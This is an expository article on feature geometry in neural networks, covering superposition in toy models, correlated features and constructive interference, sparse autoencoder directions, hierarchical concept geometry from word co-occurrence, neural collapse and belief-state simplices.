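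In the worked example, this is only partly true. The parent *p* is perpendicular to each of the steps *e*₁ − *p*, *e*₂ − *p* and *e*₃ − *p*, but the steps have a cosine of −1/2 with each other. The new description also has four vectors in three dimensions, arranged as a triangle and a line perpendicular to it. The toy model arranges unrelated features in superposition the same way. Here, though, the network hasn't changed, and there are more vectors than dimensions only because the new list counts the parent separately from its children and the three steps always add up to zero.

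### Four checks

Before interpreting a simplex, one can compare it with what each account predicts. For *k* vectors of equal length with equal cosines, measured before any centring on the group itself, the two ideal cases look like this:

| Check | Packing of unrelated features | Members of a category |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the origin | At the centre of the simplex | Outside the simplex, which is displaced along the parent vector |
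| Dimensions spanned by the *k* vectors | *k* − 1 | *k* |
| Cosine between two vectors | −1/(*k* − 1) | Zero or positive |
| Exchanging the labels | The loss stays the same | Held-out words no longer match their class |

In the toy model, an input with no active features produces the zero activation vector, so the origin has a clear meaning. In a language model, the origin is only a convention. The average of the whole vocabulary is a reasonable choice because it places words unrelated to the category near zero. The average of the category itself is the only choice that makes the check useless.

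Counting dimensions also takes some judgement, because measurement errors will keep three vectors from lying exactly in a plane. The eigenvalues of their table of dot products can help. For unit vectors in a perfect triangular packing, these are 3/2, 3/2 and 0, compared with 1, 1 and 1 for three orthogonal vectors. If the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, the shared part is missing. If *k* corners span fewer than *k* − 1 dimensions, as in a pentagon, they cannot be a category with freely adjustable members.

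The origin, the dimensions and the cosines are three views of one quantity. If every vector has length one and every pair has cosine *c*, the squared length of their mean is

(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*) / *k*.

This is zero for the packing, 1/*k* for orthogonal vectors and more than 1/*k* when the cosines are positive. Confirming all three predictions therefore provides one piece of evidence, not three. Negative cosines are also ambiguous, because toy networks can place mutually exclusive features at opposite corners.

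Orthogonal vectors are just as ambiguous. In Gemma, the vectors for a group of unrelated words are almost orthogonal and their average is well away from zero, so the group passes the first three checks for a category. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* raised the same difficulty about the simplices. Only exchanging the labels, as in the held-out test with shuffled word vectors, distinguishes the animal classes from a list of unrelated words such as "toaster" and "yo-yo".

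Swapping two features and recomputing the loss is harder in a large network than in the toy model. A practical way to test a suspected packing there would be to train a second network on the same data from different random starting weights. If the features for French, bridges and years formed a triangle only by chance in the first run, they will probably have different neighbours in the second, while the features for mammal, bird and fish should form a triangle again.

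## Toy models given correlated features: opposite corners, clusters and circles

Training a second network and comparing each feature's neighbours reveals arbitrary packing only if chance alone decides which features are packed together. Elhage and colleagues considered a similar test for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, but noted that which features share a subspace depends strongly on which tend to occur together and which exclude one another. The same neighbours can therefore appear in every run, even if the network packed them together only to save space.

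### Two features in one dimension

Elhage and colleagues tested two kinds of related features. In a correlated set, the features are active on the same inputs, though each takes its own random value between 0 and 1. Their example is an image classifier, where fur, ears and eyes tend to appear together, and so do corners, windows and doors. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active on any input.

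The smallest case, with two features and one dimension, already separates the two kinds. The network can represent only feature A, or give A and B opposite directions, or give both the same direction, so that each readout is the average of the two values. If the biases are zero, the average squared error on inputs where the set is active comes to:

| Directions of A and B | Always active together | Never active together |
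|---|---|---|
| Only A has a direction | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Opposite | 0.33 | 0 |
| The same, each with squared length 1/2 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Storing two features, A and B, in opposite directions causes no error if they are never active together. If they are always active together, their values cancel, and the error is as large as if the network had dropped one of them. Giving both the same direction then causes only a quarter of that error. The network keeps the sum of A and B, which is their first principal component, and loses the difference.

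In the experiments, correlated features were orthogonal where possible. Otherwise they lay close together, with a positive overlap, and they merged only when the network did not have room to represent them separately. Anticorrelated features tended to lie opposite one another.

In a larger network with two sets of correlated features, those within each set were nearly orthogonal, although the network as a whole was in superposition. If real networks are similar, a method such as principal component analysis (PCA) could be reliable on pictures of animals alone but misleading on all pictures together.

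### A hexagon of pairs and an octahedron

Elhage and colleagues next put three correlated pairs of features into two dimensions. When the features were very sparse, they formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side, whereas six independent features do not form a hexagon in these models.

The hexagon works because the members of a pair cancel each other's false readouts. Suppose one pair lies at 0 and 60 degrees and both members have value 1. Each has a readout of 1.5, which shorter columns can correct. The features next to the pair, at 120 and 300 degrees, each receive +1/2 from one member and −1/2 from the other, so their readouts are 0. The remaining two have negative readouts, which the ReLU sets to 0. If the members were instead 120 degrees apart, each would have a readout of only 1/2, and the absent feature between them would have a readout of 1.

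As the features became less sparse, the members of each pair moved together and merged, until the network's solution matched that of PCA. Elhage and colleagues conclude that PCA and superposition are complementary strategies, with correlation favouring PCA and sparsity favouring superposition.

In another experiment, two correlated sets of three features shared three dimensions. The network first learned a linear solution like PCA's and then rearranged it in distinct steps, usually ending with an octahedron. Each axis held one feature from each set, pointing in opposite directions. For the image classifier, fur might lie opposite windows, ears opposite doors and eyes opposite corners. A picture of an animal then activates three perpendicular directions, which don't interfere, and the ReLU removes the negative readouts of the building features. Errors arise only when a picture contains both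 an animal and a building.

There are six ways to pair the two sets, all equally good. The correlations keep fur from lying opposite ears, but which building feature lies opposite fur is random, so the shape is only partly meaningful. Features that point in opposite directions also don't necessarily have opposite meanings, since windows are not the opposite of fur.

### When overlap helps

These experiments do not explain why related features cluster in language models, because the toy networks place correlated features side by side only when they have too few dimensions to put them at right angles. This is partly because fur and ears switch on together in the synthetic data but take independent values, so merging them always loses information.

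In text, one word often predicts others. Prieto and colleagues describe such data as approximately low-rank, meaning a few principal components capture most of the variation. They argue that overlaps between features can then improve the reconstruction instead of only adding noise, an effect they call constructive interference.

A small example shows how it works. Suppose a text is about a mammal, a bird or no animal at all, and a network has to store the three features "mammal", "bird" and "animal" in two dimensions. Give the animal feature a direction of 0 degrees, mammal 60 degrees and bird −60 degrees, each with squared length 2/3. The dot product is 1/3 between animal and either class, and −1/3 between mammal and bird. For a text about a mammal, the mammal and animal features are both 1, and the readouts are

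mammal: 2/3 + 1/3 = 1,  animal: 2/3 + 1/3 = 1,  bird: −1/3 + 1/3 = 0.

All three readouts are exact without a ReLU or a bias. A third of the mammal readout comes from interference by the animal feature, and the readout would be too low without it. The scheme depends on the rule that every mammal or bird is an animal, which makes the animal feature the sum of the other two.

Prieto and colleagues derive the general version for an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. If *m* principal components capture all the variation, the best linear autoencoder with *m* dimensions projects the data onto those components. The interference on feature *i* is then (1 − ‖*W*ᵢ‖²)*f*ᵢ, which is exactly the part of the feature missing from its own column's contribution, ‖*W*ᵢ‖²*f*ᵢ. They call a feature's superposition linear if a linear decoder can recover the feature to within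 a set tolerance, and non-linear if the decoder needs a nonlinearity such as a ReLU. The superposition in the mammal example is linear, while that in the antipodal pairs and pentagons of the uniform toy model is non-linear.

Linear superposition also uses smaller weights. When a network filters out interference, the squared lengths of its columns add up to roughly *d*, the number of represented features. For a projection, they add up to *m*, the number of dimensions. In the mammal example, this total is 3 × 2/3 = 2. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the total would be about 10,000 with filtering and 1,000 for a projection. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights, therefore favours the projection if the data are close enough to low-rank for the projection to reconstruct them well.

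### Twelve features on a cycle

Prieto and colleagues generated data with twelve features arranged in a circle, like the months of the year, to see both kinds of superposition in one experiment. For each sample, they picked a point on the circle and switched each feature on with a probability that fell with its distance from that point. With the default settings in their appendix, the nearest feature is on about 95 per cent of the time, its two neighbours about 91 per cent, and the feature opposite it about 0.1 per cent.

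They trained autoencoders with and without a ReLU, varying the number of dimensions:

| Dimensions | Linear autoencoder | ReLU autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | Circular structure from the leading principal components | The same circular structure |
| 6 to 10 | Still the leading principal components | Antipodal pairs |
| 12 | Twelve orthogonal directions | Twelve orthogonal directions |

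The change at six dimensions fits the earlier geometry, since six dimensions are just enough to hold twelve features in antipodal pairs. With fewer dimensions, some features must overlap positively, and the circle places that overlap between features that tend to be active together. With twelve dimensions, each feature has its own direction, and the circle disappears from the weights even though the data are equally cyclic.

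In two dimensions, the ideal circle is a regular polygon with twelve corners, one for each month. It is as regular as the pentagons in the uniform toy model, but the order of its labels matters. Twelve features can be arranged around a circle in about 20 million ways, not counting rotations and reflections, and only one matches the order in the data. Swapping February and August would raise the loss, because February would then be far from January and March.

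One limitation is that these features are not sparse, since about four of the twelve are active in an average sample with the default settings. Elhage and colleagues had found that dense, correlated features favour PCA, so the circle is less surprising here than it would be with rare features, and real words are a harder test.

### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

For that test, Prieto and colleagues built Bag-of-Words Superposition (BOWS) from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out prepositions and common words such as "the". Each sample is a list of 10,000 zeros and ones showing which of these words appear in twenty consecutive lines or paragraphs. This gave 1,621,198 samples for training and 180,133 for validation. The network is the ReLU autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, with words in place of random numbers. The features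 are therefore correlated as they are in real text, and every feature is still known in advance.

With 200 dimensions, the words' directions formed clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports. The science cluster contained smaller ones for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions and reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, as expected from the argument about squared lengths. They looked for clusters in flat maps drawn with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. Such maps can exaggerate the gaps between groups, but two other mapping methods showed similar clusters.

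The months formed a circle in an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions. In the articles, January appears more often with February and December than with August, and PCA on the raw word lists already produces the circle. The network's columns are arranged the same way, and "Christmas" and "summer" point towards the months they occur with. No two months were exactly orthogonal. A linear decoder recovered the months with an *R*² of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect.

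Reconstructing a word with and without the words that usually accompany it gives more direct evidence that overlap helps. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, its readout was about 0.2 instead of 1. Interference from other words, such as "December", improved its reconstruction in 81 per cent of the validation samples that contained it. If all twelve months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members were almost impossible to reconstruct on their own, but in real samples their *R*² was above 0.5. The ReLU and a negative bias still help by keeping "Beatles" from appearing in the output whenever a text discusses similar music.

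Most words were not in linear superposition. In a network with 800 dimensions and an *R*² threshold of 0.5, 522 words passed the linear test, while 4,073 needed a non-linear decoder. The 522 were the most frequent words, and a linear decoder can also succeed when a frequent word has a dimension almost to itself. The count therefore doesn't measure how common constructive interference is. Words that depend on the ReLU can also benefit from constructive interference, as "Beatles" does.

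Different groups of words also lose their structure at different widths. As the number of dimensions grew, the months became nearly orthogonal while the rarer Roman numerals were still in order. A missing circle therefore doesn't prove that the correlations are missing, since the network may have enough dimensions to make the features nearly orthogonal anyway.

Prieto and colleagues found that words cluster by meaning even when the network barely represents them (*R*² below 0.3). The network had placed a rare medical term among other medical terms without storing enough information to tell whether that term was present. A concept's position near related concepts is therefore weak evidence that a network represents it accurately.

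### Circles and clusters in language models

Researchers have found that language models represent the months and the weekdays in circles, and that related features form clusters. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a post from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argued that superposition alone cannot explain such structure and that a full explanation may need additional concepts or even a new theory.

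Prieto and colleagues' results answer part of this objection. Regular packings of independent features don't explain why January lies beside February or why medical terms lie together. If the features have the correlations of real text, an autoencoder produces both patterns just by compressing them. The circle can consist of twelve ordinary features, each with one direction, so it doesn't require a special circular feature.

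Prieto and colleagues also trained a small transformer, the architecture used in current language models, on WikiText-103. Word clusters and the circle of months appeared again. But at each position the transformer had to predict which words had already appeared, which is much closer to reconstructing a bag of words than to predicting the next word. The experiment shows that the geometry persists when the architecture changes, but not that it has the same cause in Gemma or Claude.

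Circles can also form without any correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. No pair of numbers appeared twice, so there was no co-occurrence pattern to learn, but the network still arranged the numbers in circles. It had learned the sines and cosines it needed for the addition. A second network, trained to give the compass direction from one American city to another, learned a map. Prieto and colleagues call the features in both networks value-coding, meaning that they represent a quantity such as a coordinate, while presence-coding features represent whether something is there.

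They confirmed that the networks used these quantities by removing parts of the vectors. The map network's accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent when they kept only the coordinates, and to 22 per cent when they removed only the coordinates. They suggest checking whether a shape matches the features' co-occurrence pattern, and leave harder cases to future work. Months in a language model may be such a case, because months co-occur in calendar order, but a model that can work out which month comes two after November might also have learned a circle for the calculation.

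These curved shapes are compatible with superposition. The linear representation hypothesis describes an activation as a weighted sum of vectors, one for each concept. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) extends this sum by letting each concept contribute a point on a curve or surface instead of a multiple of one vector. Modell fitted such a curve in Llama 2-7B to the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books, and found that the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s were roughly linearly separable. Moving the model's activations along the curve changed the years it gave for famous works, so the model uses this structure.

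### Nearby directions in a sparse autoencoder

In real networks, the usual tool for finding feature directions is a sparse autoencoder. It reverses the shape of the toy model, with a hidden layer much wider than its input. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the version they applied to Claude 3 Sonnet. An encoder with a ReLU turns an activation vector *x* into a long list of feature values *f*ᵢ, most of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds the vector as

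*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …,

where *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a multiple of Σ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖, a penalty that keeps most features inactive. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco, near the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away. Constructive interference could explain this, since texts about the bridge often mention other places in the city. But the directions found depend on the autoencoder as well as on Claude. A single San Francisco feature in the autoencoder with one million features became two in the next larger one and eleven in the largest. Claude was the same each time,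 so the number of neighbouring features an autoencoder finds is weak evidence of how crowded the model is.

The sparsity penalty can create overlap by itself. In the earlier example, the animal vector has length 3, the step from animal to mammal 4 and the mammal vector 5. An autoencoder can reconstruct a mammal from the animal vector and the step, with a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7, or from the mammal vector alone, with a penalty of 5. Both reconstructions are exact, so the second has the lower loss. The same is true for birds. The resulting directions for mammal and bird both contain the animal vector, and each has a cosine of 0.6 with it.

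Park and colleagues warned about this overlap. The animal feature can also stay inactive on a text about a mammal, because the mammal feature already covers it. A researcher who uses the animal feature to find every text about animals would miss many. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, report that sparse autoencoders do not split hierarchical features robustly. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* builds the hierarchy into the autoencoder, which improved its reconstructions.

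Curved structures cause a related problem. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), sparse autoencoders cover a curved structure with many localized and partly redundant features instead of recovering it as a unit. A row of nearby directions could therefore be pieces of one curve rather than separate concepts.

Related directions also overlap when they are found without a sparse autoencoder. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, constructed 32 directions in Llama and Qwen models from pairs of opposites such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. They compared these with a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on the same scales. When people's ratings on two scales were correlated, the models' directions for those scales tended to be similar. Three principal components would explain about 9 per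 cent of the variance in the 32 directions if the directions were orthogonal, but three components explained more than 45 per cent in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

These overlaps affect what the models write. When Kozlowski and Boutyline moved "piano" towards "beautiful", the model also became more likely to call it soft. Across all pairs of scales, such side effects grew with the cosine between the two directions. But their directions are averages over word pairs, and the average for beautiful–ugly may include a general contrast between good and bad. Directions without such extra contrasts might have smaller side effects.

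Nearness on a feature map is a reason to suspect that two features are related, but it doesn't prove that the model treats them as kinds of one thing. "Christmas" and "December" are close because they occur together, not because they belong to one category. Features separated by a large angle can still be related, since some correlated features in the toy experiments are at right angles.

### Shapes whose labels matter

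The mammal example also contains a small concept polytope, the segment between the tips of the mammal and bird vectors. The segment's midpoint lies in the direction of the animal vector, and the segment is perpendicular to that vector, as Park and colleagues' theory requires of the difference between two siblings. The three features are also in superposition, because they share two dimensions and overlap. One arrangement can therefore be both a packing and a category, although the siblings here have a cosine of −1/2, while those in Gemma have positive cosines.

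Prieto and colleagues note that the category polytopes of Park and colleagues differ from the regular ones in the uniform toy model. The correlated experiments show that superposition does not distinguish the two. The ideal polygon of months is centred on the origin and has far more corners than dimensions, like a packing of unrelated features, but swapping two of its labels would raise the loss. To tell whether a shape has meaning, one has to know how its features occur together, which cannot be determined from geometry alone.

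The same statistics matter in language models, and *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* uses them to explain the geometry of WordNet hierarchies. A network's size does not determine whether its features are arranged arbitrarily. A large language model could pack three unrelated, rare features into an arbitrary triangle, while a toy autoencoder trained on Wikipedia puts the months in calendar order.

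## Other sources of the same shapes: word co-occurrence, classifier training and belief states

Words that are close together in the WordNet tree also tend to appear close together in text. Nava and Wyart argue in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* that this tendency is enough to produce the hierarchical geometry that Park and colleagues found in Gemma.

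### The hierarchy in word counts

Nava and Wyart stripped English Wikipedia down to the words that WordNet lists as nouns. They then counted how often any two of these appeared within sixteen places of each other, giving nearer pairs more weight. If *P*ᵢⱼ is the share of the counts that belongs to words *i* and *j*, and *P*ᵢ is the overall share of word *i*, their measure of co-occurrence is

*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / (½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)).

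This value is 0 if two words appear together exactly as often as chance predicts and 2/3 if they do so twice as often. It always lies between −2 and 2. Word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, approximately factorizes the matrix *M*. The dot products between its word vectors reproduce the entries of *M* as closely as the number of dimensions allows, so patterns in the counts reappear in the vectors.

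On average, *M* falls with the number of steps *d* between two words in the WordNet tree, and the fitted curve is

*f*(*d*) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235*d*).

The fit corresponds to a parent and child appearing together about 1.8 times as often as chance predicts, and two siblings about 1.2 times.

The theory assumes that *M* depends only on this distance and that the tree is perfectly regular. Exchanging two branches below the same word then leaves every distance unchanged. Nava and Wyart use this symmetry to prove that the eigenvectors of *M*, the main directions in which the word vectors vary, come in two kinds. Some give the same value to all words at the same level of the tree. The others contrast the branches below one particular word and are zero everywhere else. In a second theorem, they show that if *f* is positive and decreasing, the largest eigenvalue belongs to an eigenvector that gives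 all words the same sign. Among the leading contrasts, those higher in the tree have eigenvalues at least as large as those further down.

In the paper's main example, "organism" branches into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". For these seven words, the fitted curve gives the following leading eigenvectors:

| Eigenvalue | Words with positive values | Words with negative values |
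|---|---|---|
| 3.47 | all seven | none |
| 2.71 | animal, bird, fish | plant, flower, tree |
| 1.80 | bird | fish |
| 1.80 | flower | tree |

The remaining three compare words at different levels. The last two rows have equal eigenvalues, so any mixture of those two contrasts is also an eigenvector, and measured directions can blend them. Nava and Wyart found the same sequence in word2vec vectors and in the whitened unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B.

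For a broader test, they selected 11,735 nouns, each matched to one WordNet sense and one Gemma token. From these they sampled fifteen-word trees in which every word above the bottom level has two children. Twenty-one starting words had enough descendants, and each supplied up to 5,000 trees. For each tree, they compared the spaces spanned by the top *k* predicted and top *k* measured eigenvectors. Identical spaces score 1, and the score expected by chance is *k*/15. Word2vec and Gemma both scored substantially higher than a control that randomly reassigned the vectors, and also higher than a stricter control that shuffled them only within each tree. The result also held for Gemma without whitening, although Park and colleagues no longer found right angles when they omitted that step.

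The agreement with Gemma is more informative than the agreement with word2vec. Nava and Wyart computed their word2vec vectors directly from the top 2,048 eigenvectors of *M*, without training a network, so that agreement mainly confirms that co-occurrence follows the tree. Gemma's vectors come from next-token training and could have turned out differently. However, the agreement was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama 3.2 1B.

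### What the counts explain about concept polytopes

In the idealized model, the vectors for a word's children all have the same length, and every pair has the same cosine, *f*(2)/*f*(0), which is about 0.08. Three children therefore form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron, with the origin outside the shape. Such a simplex looks like a category, but it doesn't require a shortage of dimensions or a rule about how adding a vector should change the model's output.

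The right angles between levels also follow, at least approximately. Suppose "animal" has two branches, one containing "bird" and two kinds of bird, the other "fish" and two kinds of fish, and let the vector for each category be the average of its words. The branches are mirror images, so the bird and fish averages project equally far onto the animal average. If the animal category contained only these six words, its average would be the midpoint between the two branches, and the step from animal to bird would be exactly perpendicular to the animal average. But the category also contains the word "animal", which belongs to neither branch and moves the angle slightly away from 90 degrees. With the fitted curve, the cosine is about −0.02.

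Full word lists give right angles even for nonsense categories, so Nava and Wyart also used separate 70 per cent samples, as Park and colleagues had done in their revision. They built vectors from the fitted curve alone and applied Park and colleagues' estimator to them. The cosine between a parent and the step down to its child was again close to zero, though with more scatter than in Gemma, and it moved away from zero when they assigned random parents. A model built only from word counts reproduces the result that had separated real categories from made-up ones, so that result is not evidence that Gemma has a mechanism specific to hierarchies.

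Park and colleagues' theory predicts exact right angles, so any deviation is an error of estimation or training, whereas the co-occurrence account predicts only approximate ones, even without noise. The cosines between siblings favour co-occurrence. Because *f* is positive, the co-occurrence account requires siblings such as bird and fish to have a positive dot product, and in Gemma they do. The exact vectors of Theorem 4 would give them a slightly negative one.

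Nava and Wyart conclude that this organization may be useful for a model's function "but is not driven by it". This goes beyond their evidence, because they did not train a language model on text with altered word counts to see whether its geometry changed. The explanations may also be compatible, since co-occurrence could explain why training arrives at such vectors, while Park and colleagues describe how those vectors affect the output.

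Co-occurrence may explain less inside the network, where a word's vector depends on the sentence around it. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) gave 23 models from six families about 1,000 words, first in a neutral prompt and then in prompts about, for example, their sensory properties or a typical situation. Changing the prompt moved each word's vector differently, and the most common direction of movement explained only 7 to 15 per cent of the variation. Concrete words moved in more consistent directions than abstract ones. The pattern was similar enough across models that the movements in one helped predict those of held-out words in another.

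Hu and colleagues conclude that the geometry the models share cannot be reduced to co-occurrence statistics, and report that scrambling the context destroys the agreement between models. Their claim is about concepts in general rather than hierarchies, so it does not contradict Nava and Wyart. But it suggests that a triangle of mammal, bird and fish in an inner layer could change shape from one prompt to the next, which a single table of word counts would not predict.

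### A regular simplex with meaningful labels

Image classifiers can produce a regular simplex whose corners correspond to classes such as "car", "truck" and "dog". Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training classifiers long after they had stopped making errors on their training pictures. The last-layer activation vectors of all the pictures in a class converged on the class average. Measured from the overall mean, the averages of the *K* classes became equally long, with a cosine of −1/(*K* − 1) between any two. The weight vectors for scoring the classes took on the same shape, and the network came to choose the class whose average was nearest to a picture's activation vector. Papyan and colleagues call this neural collapse.

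They observed neural collapse in three standard architectures and on seven datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet photographs. The conditions were fairly specific: every class had the same number of training pictures, every picture had exactly one label, the loss was cross-entropy, and training continued towards zero loss after the network already classified every training picture correctly. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning (2022)* adds that the collapse occurs on the training pictures but may not occur on new ones.

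Subtracting the mean produces part of the pattern automatically. Abrahao (2026) proves in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that if any *K* vectors have equal lengths after their mean is subtracted, the average pairwise cosine of the centred vectors is exactly −1/(*K* − 1). For ten such vectors, the average is −1/9 even if some of them nearly coincide. Abrahao had earlier taken such averages as evidence of a simplex and now withdraws that claim. Nearly equal cosines across all pairs are better evidence, and Papyan and colleagues checked for this separately.

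Unlike the class averages, the class weights end up centred on the origin without mean subtraction. A component shared by all the class weights has no effect on the softmax probabilities, and weight decay penalizes its length, so training removes it. In a language model, the component shared by mammal, bird and fish remains because other words lack it. If a network classified inputs only as mammal, bird or fish, the triangle formed by the three class weights would be centred on the origin, as in the toy model.

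A regular shape is therefore not enough to identify a packing. The classifier's simplex has the same angles as the toy model's triangles and tetrahedra, and each class has the same feature dimensionality, (*K* − 1)/*K*. But its corners are classes that people chose, and it can form even when the network has more dimensions than classes. As in a packing, the distances between corners contain no information about meaning, since "car" is as far from "truck" as from "dog", and swapping two class names before training would produce the same shape. Membership is not arbitrary, however, because every class has a corner, whereas the toy network left most of its 400 features without a direction.

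### From image classes to next words

A language model is also a classifier, with one class for each token, but a context can have several correct continuations. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, extend the theory to this case. They represent the training text as a table *S* with a row for every token and a column for every context. An entry is 1 if the token ever follows the context and 0 otherwise. They treat the context vectors as free variables, ignoring the network that would produce them, and work out which arrangement minimizes the loss as the penalty on large weights shrinks to zero.

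The dominant part of the solution depends only on which words can follow a context, while their frequencies affect a smaller part. Contexts with the same set of possible next words have vectors that point in the same direction. The dot products between word vectors are approximately the entries of *S̃S̃*ᵀ, where *S̃* is the table after subtracting the mean of each column. Words that can follow the same contexts therefore have similar vectors.

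Suppose "dog", "eagle", "tulip" and "apple" each follow one context of their own. Every pair then has a cosine of −1/3, and the four words form a regular tetrahedron. If "dog" and "eagle" also share a context, such as "The organism that hunts is", and "tulip" and "apple" share another, such as "The organism that grows roots is", the same approximation gives a cosine of 0.2 between words that share a context and −0.6 between words that don't. The words still form a tetrahedron, but it is no longer regular, and its proportions reflect the difference between animals and plants.

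*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) identifies concepts with the singular vectors of *S̃*, the directions that account for most of its variation. In a small dataset of sentences like these, the first direction separated plants from animals and the second separated mammals from other animals. A two-layer transformer also learned the broad distinctions first. It had learned the categories "animals" and "plants" by epoch 20 but learned finer properties, such as living in water, between epochs 40 and 200. Nava and Wyart derive the same coarse-to-fine order from pairs of words.

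The directions are harder to interpret in ordinary text. In simplified versions of two real text collections, most individual directions had no clear meaning, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis had to combine five to seven of them to find groups such as past-tense verbs or months. Frequency can also distort the shape, whatever the classes mean. If half the classes have more training examples than the rest, one direction separates the frequent classes from the rare ones. The theory also assumes at least as many dimensions as words, but Gemma-2B has fewer.

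Almost every long context occurs only once in the training text, so it has a single next word. The theory then predicts that the vectors for these contexts form a regular simplex, where distances don't reflect meaning. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) examined this in artificial languages. In the simplest one, each input combined one of two colours with one of four shapes, and each of the eight combinations had its own label. Early in training, transformers gave similar vectors to inputs that shared a colour or a shape, despite their different labels. In models with enough capacity, further training moved the vectors towards a regular simplex, in which a red circle is as far from a red square as from a blue star.

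Real language models do not reach that final state. Abrahao measured activation vectors near the final layer of 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, grouped the vectors by the token that came next, and sorted those tokens into ten clusters. In 13 of the models, 79 to 91 per cent of the variance was among contexts with the same next token. Full collapse would reduce that variance to zero. Differences between the clusters accounted for 4 to 12 per cent. The clusters come from an algorithm and match parts of speech only partially, so they are not categories like mammal and bird.

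During Pythia's training, the clusters' share peaked at 15 to 21 per cent within the first thousand steps, fell to between 5 and 7 per cent, and then partly recovered in four of six model sizes. Abrahao attributes the lack of collapse to the information a model needs to choose among the words in a cluster. If that choice depends on the context, contexts that lead to the same cluster cannot all have the same vector. Abrahao proves a lower bound on the spread of these vectors for clusters of two words. Language models therefore do not meet the conditions for a regular simplex, and their vectors do not form one, although parts of the theory may still explain their geometry.

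### Certainties as corners

A simplex can also represent uncertainty about something that the input never states. Suppose a transformer processes a series of rolls from one of three biased dice without being told which one. The probabilities of the three dice are never negative and add up to one, so every possible assignment is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty that a particular die produced the rolls, and points between the corners represent doubt about which die did. At the centre, all three are equally likely. If the first die shows a six half the time and the other two a quarter of the time, a single six moves the point from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found this structure in small transformers trained on such sequences. Apart from an overall average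 and a part that depends on the latest roll, the activation vector was close to a weighted average of one vector per die, with weights close to the correct Bayesian probabilities. Earlier work on belief states, which they cite, had related activation vectors to the correct probabilities for the states of a single hidden process. Yan and colleagues subtract the mean when they define the vectors for the dice, so these vectors add up to zero however many dimensions the network has.
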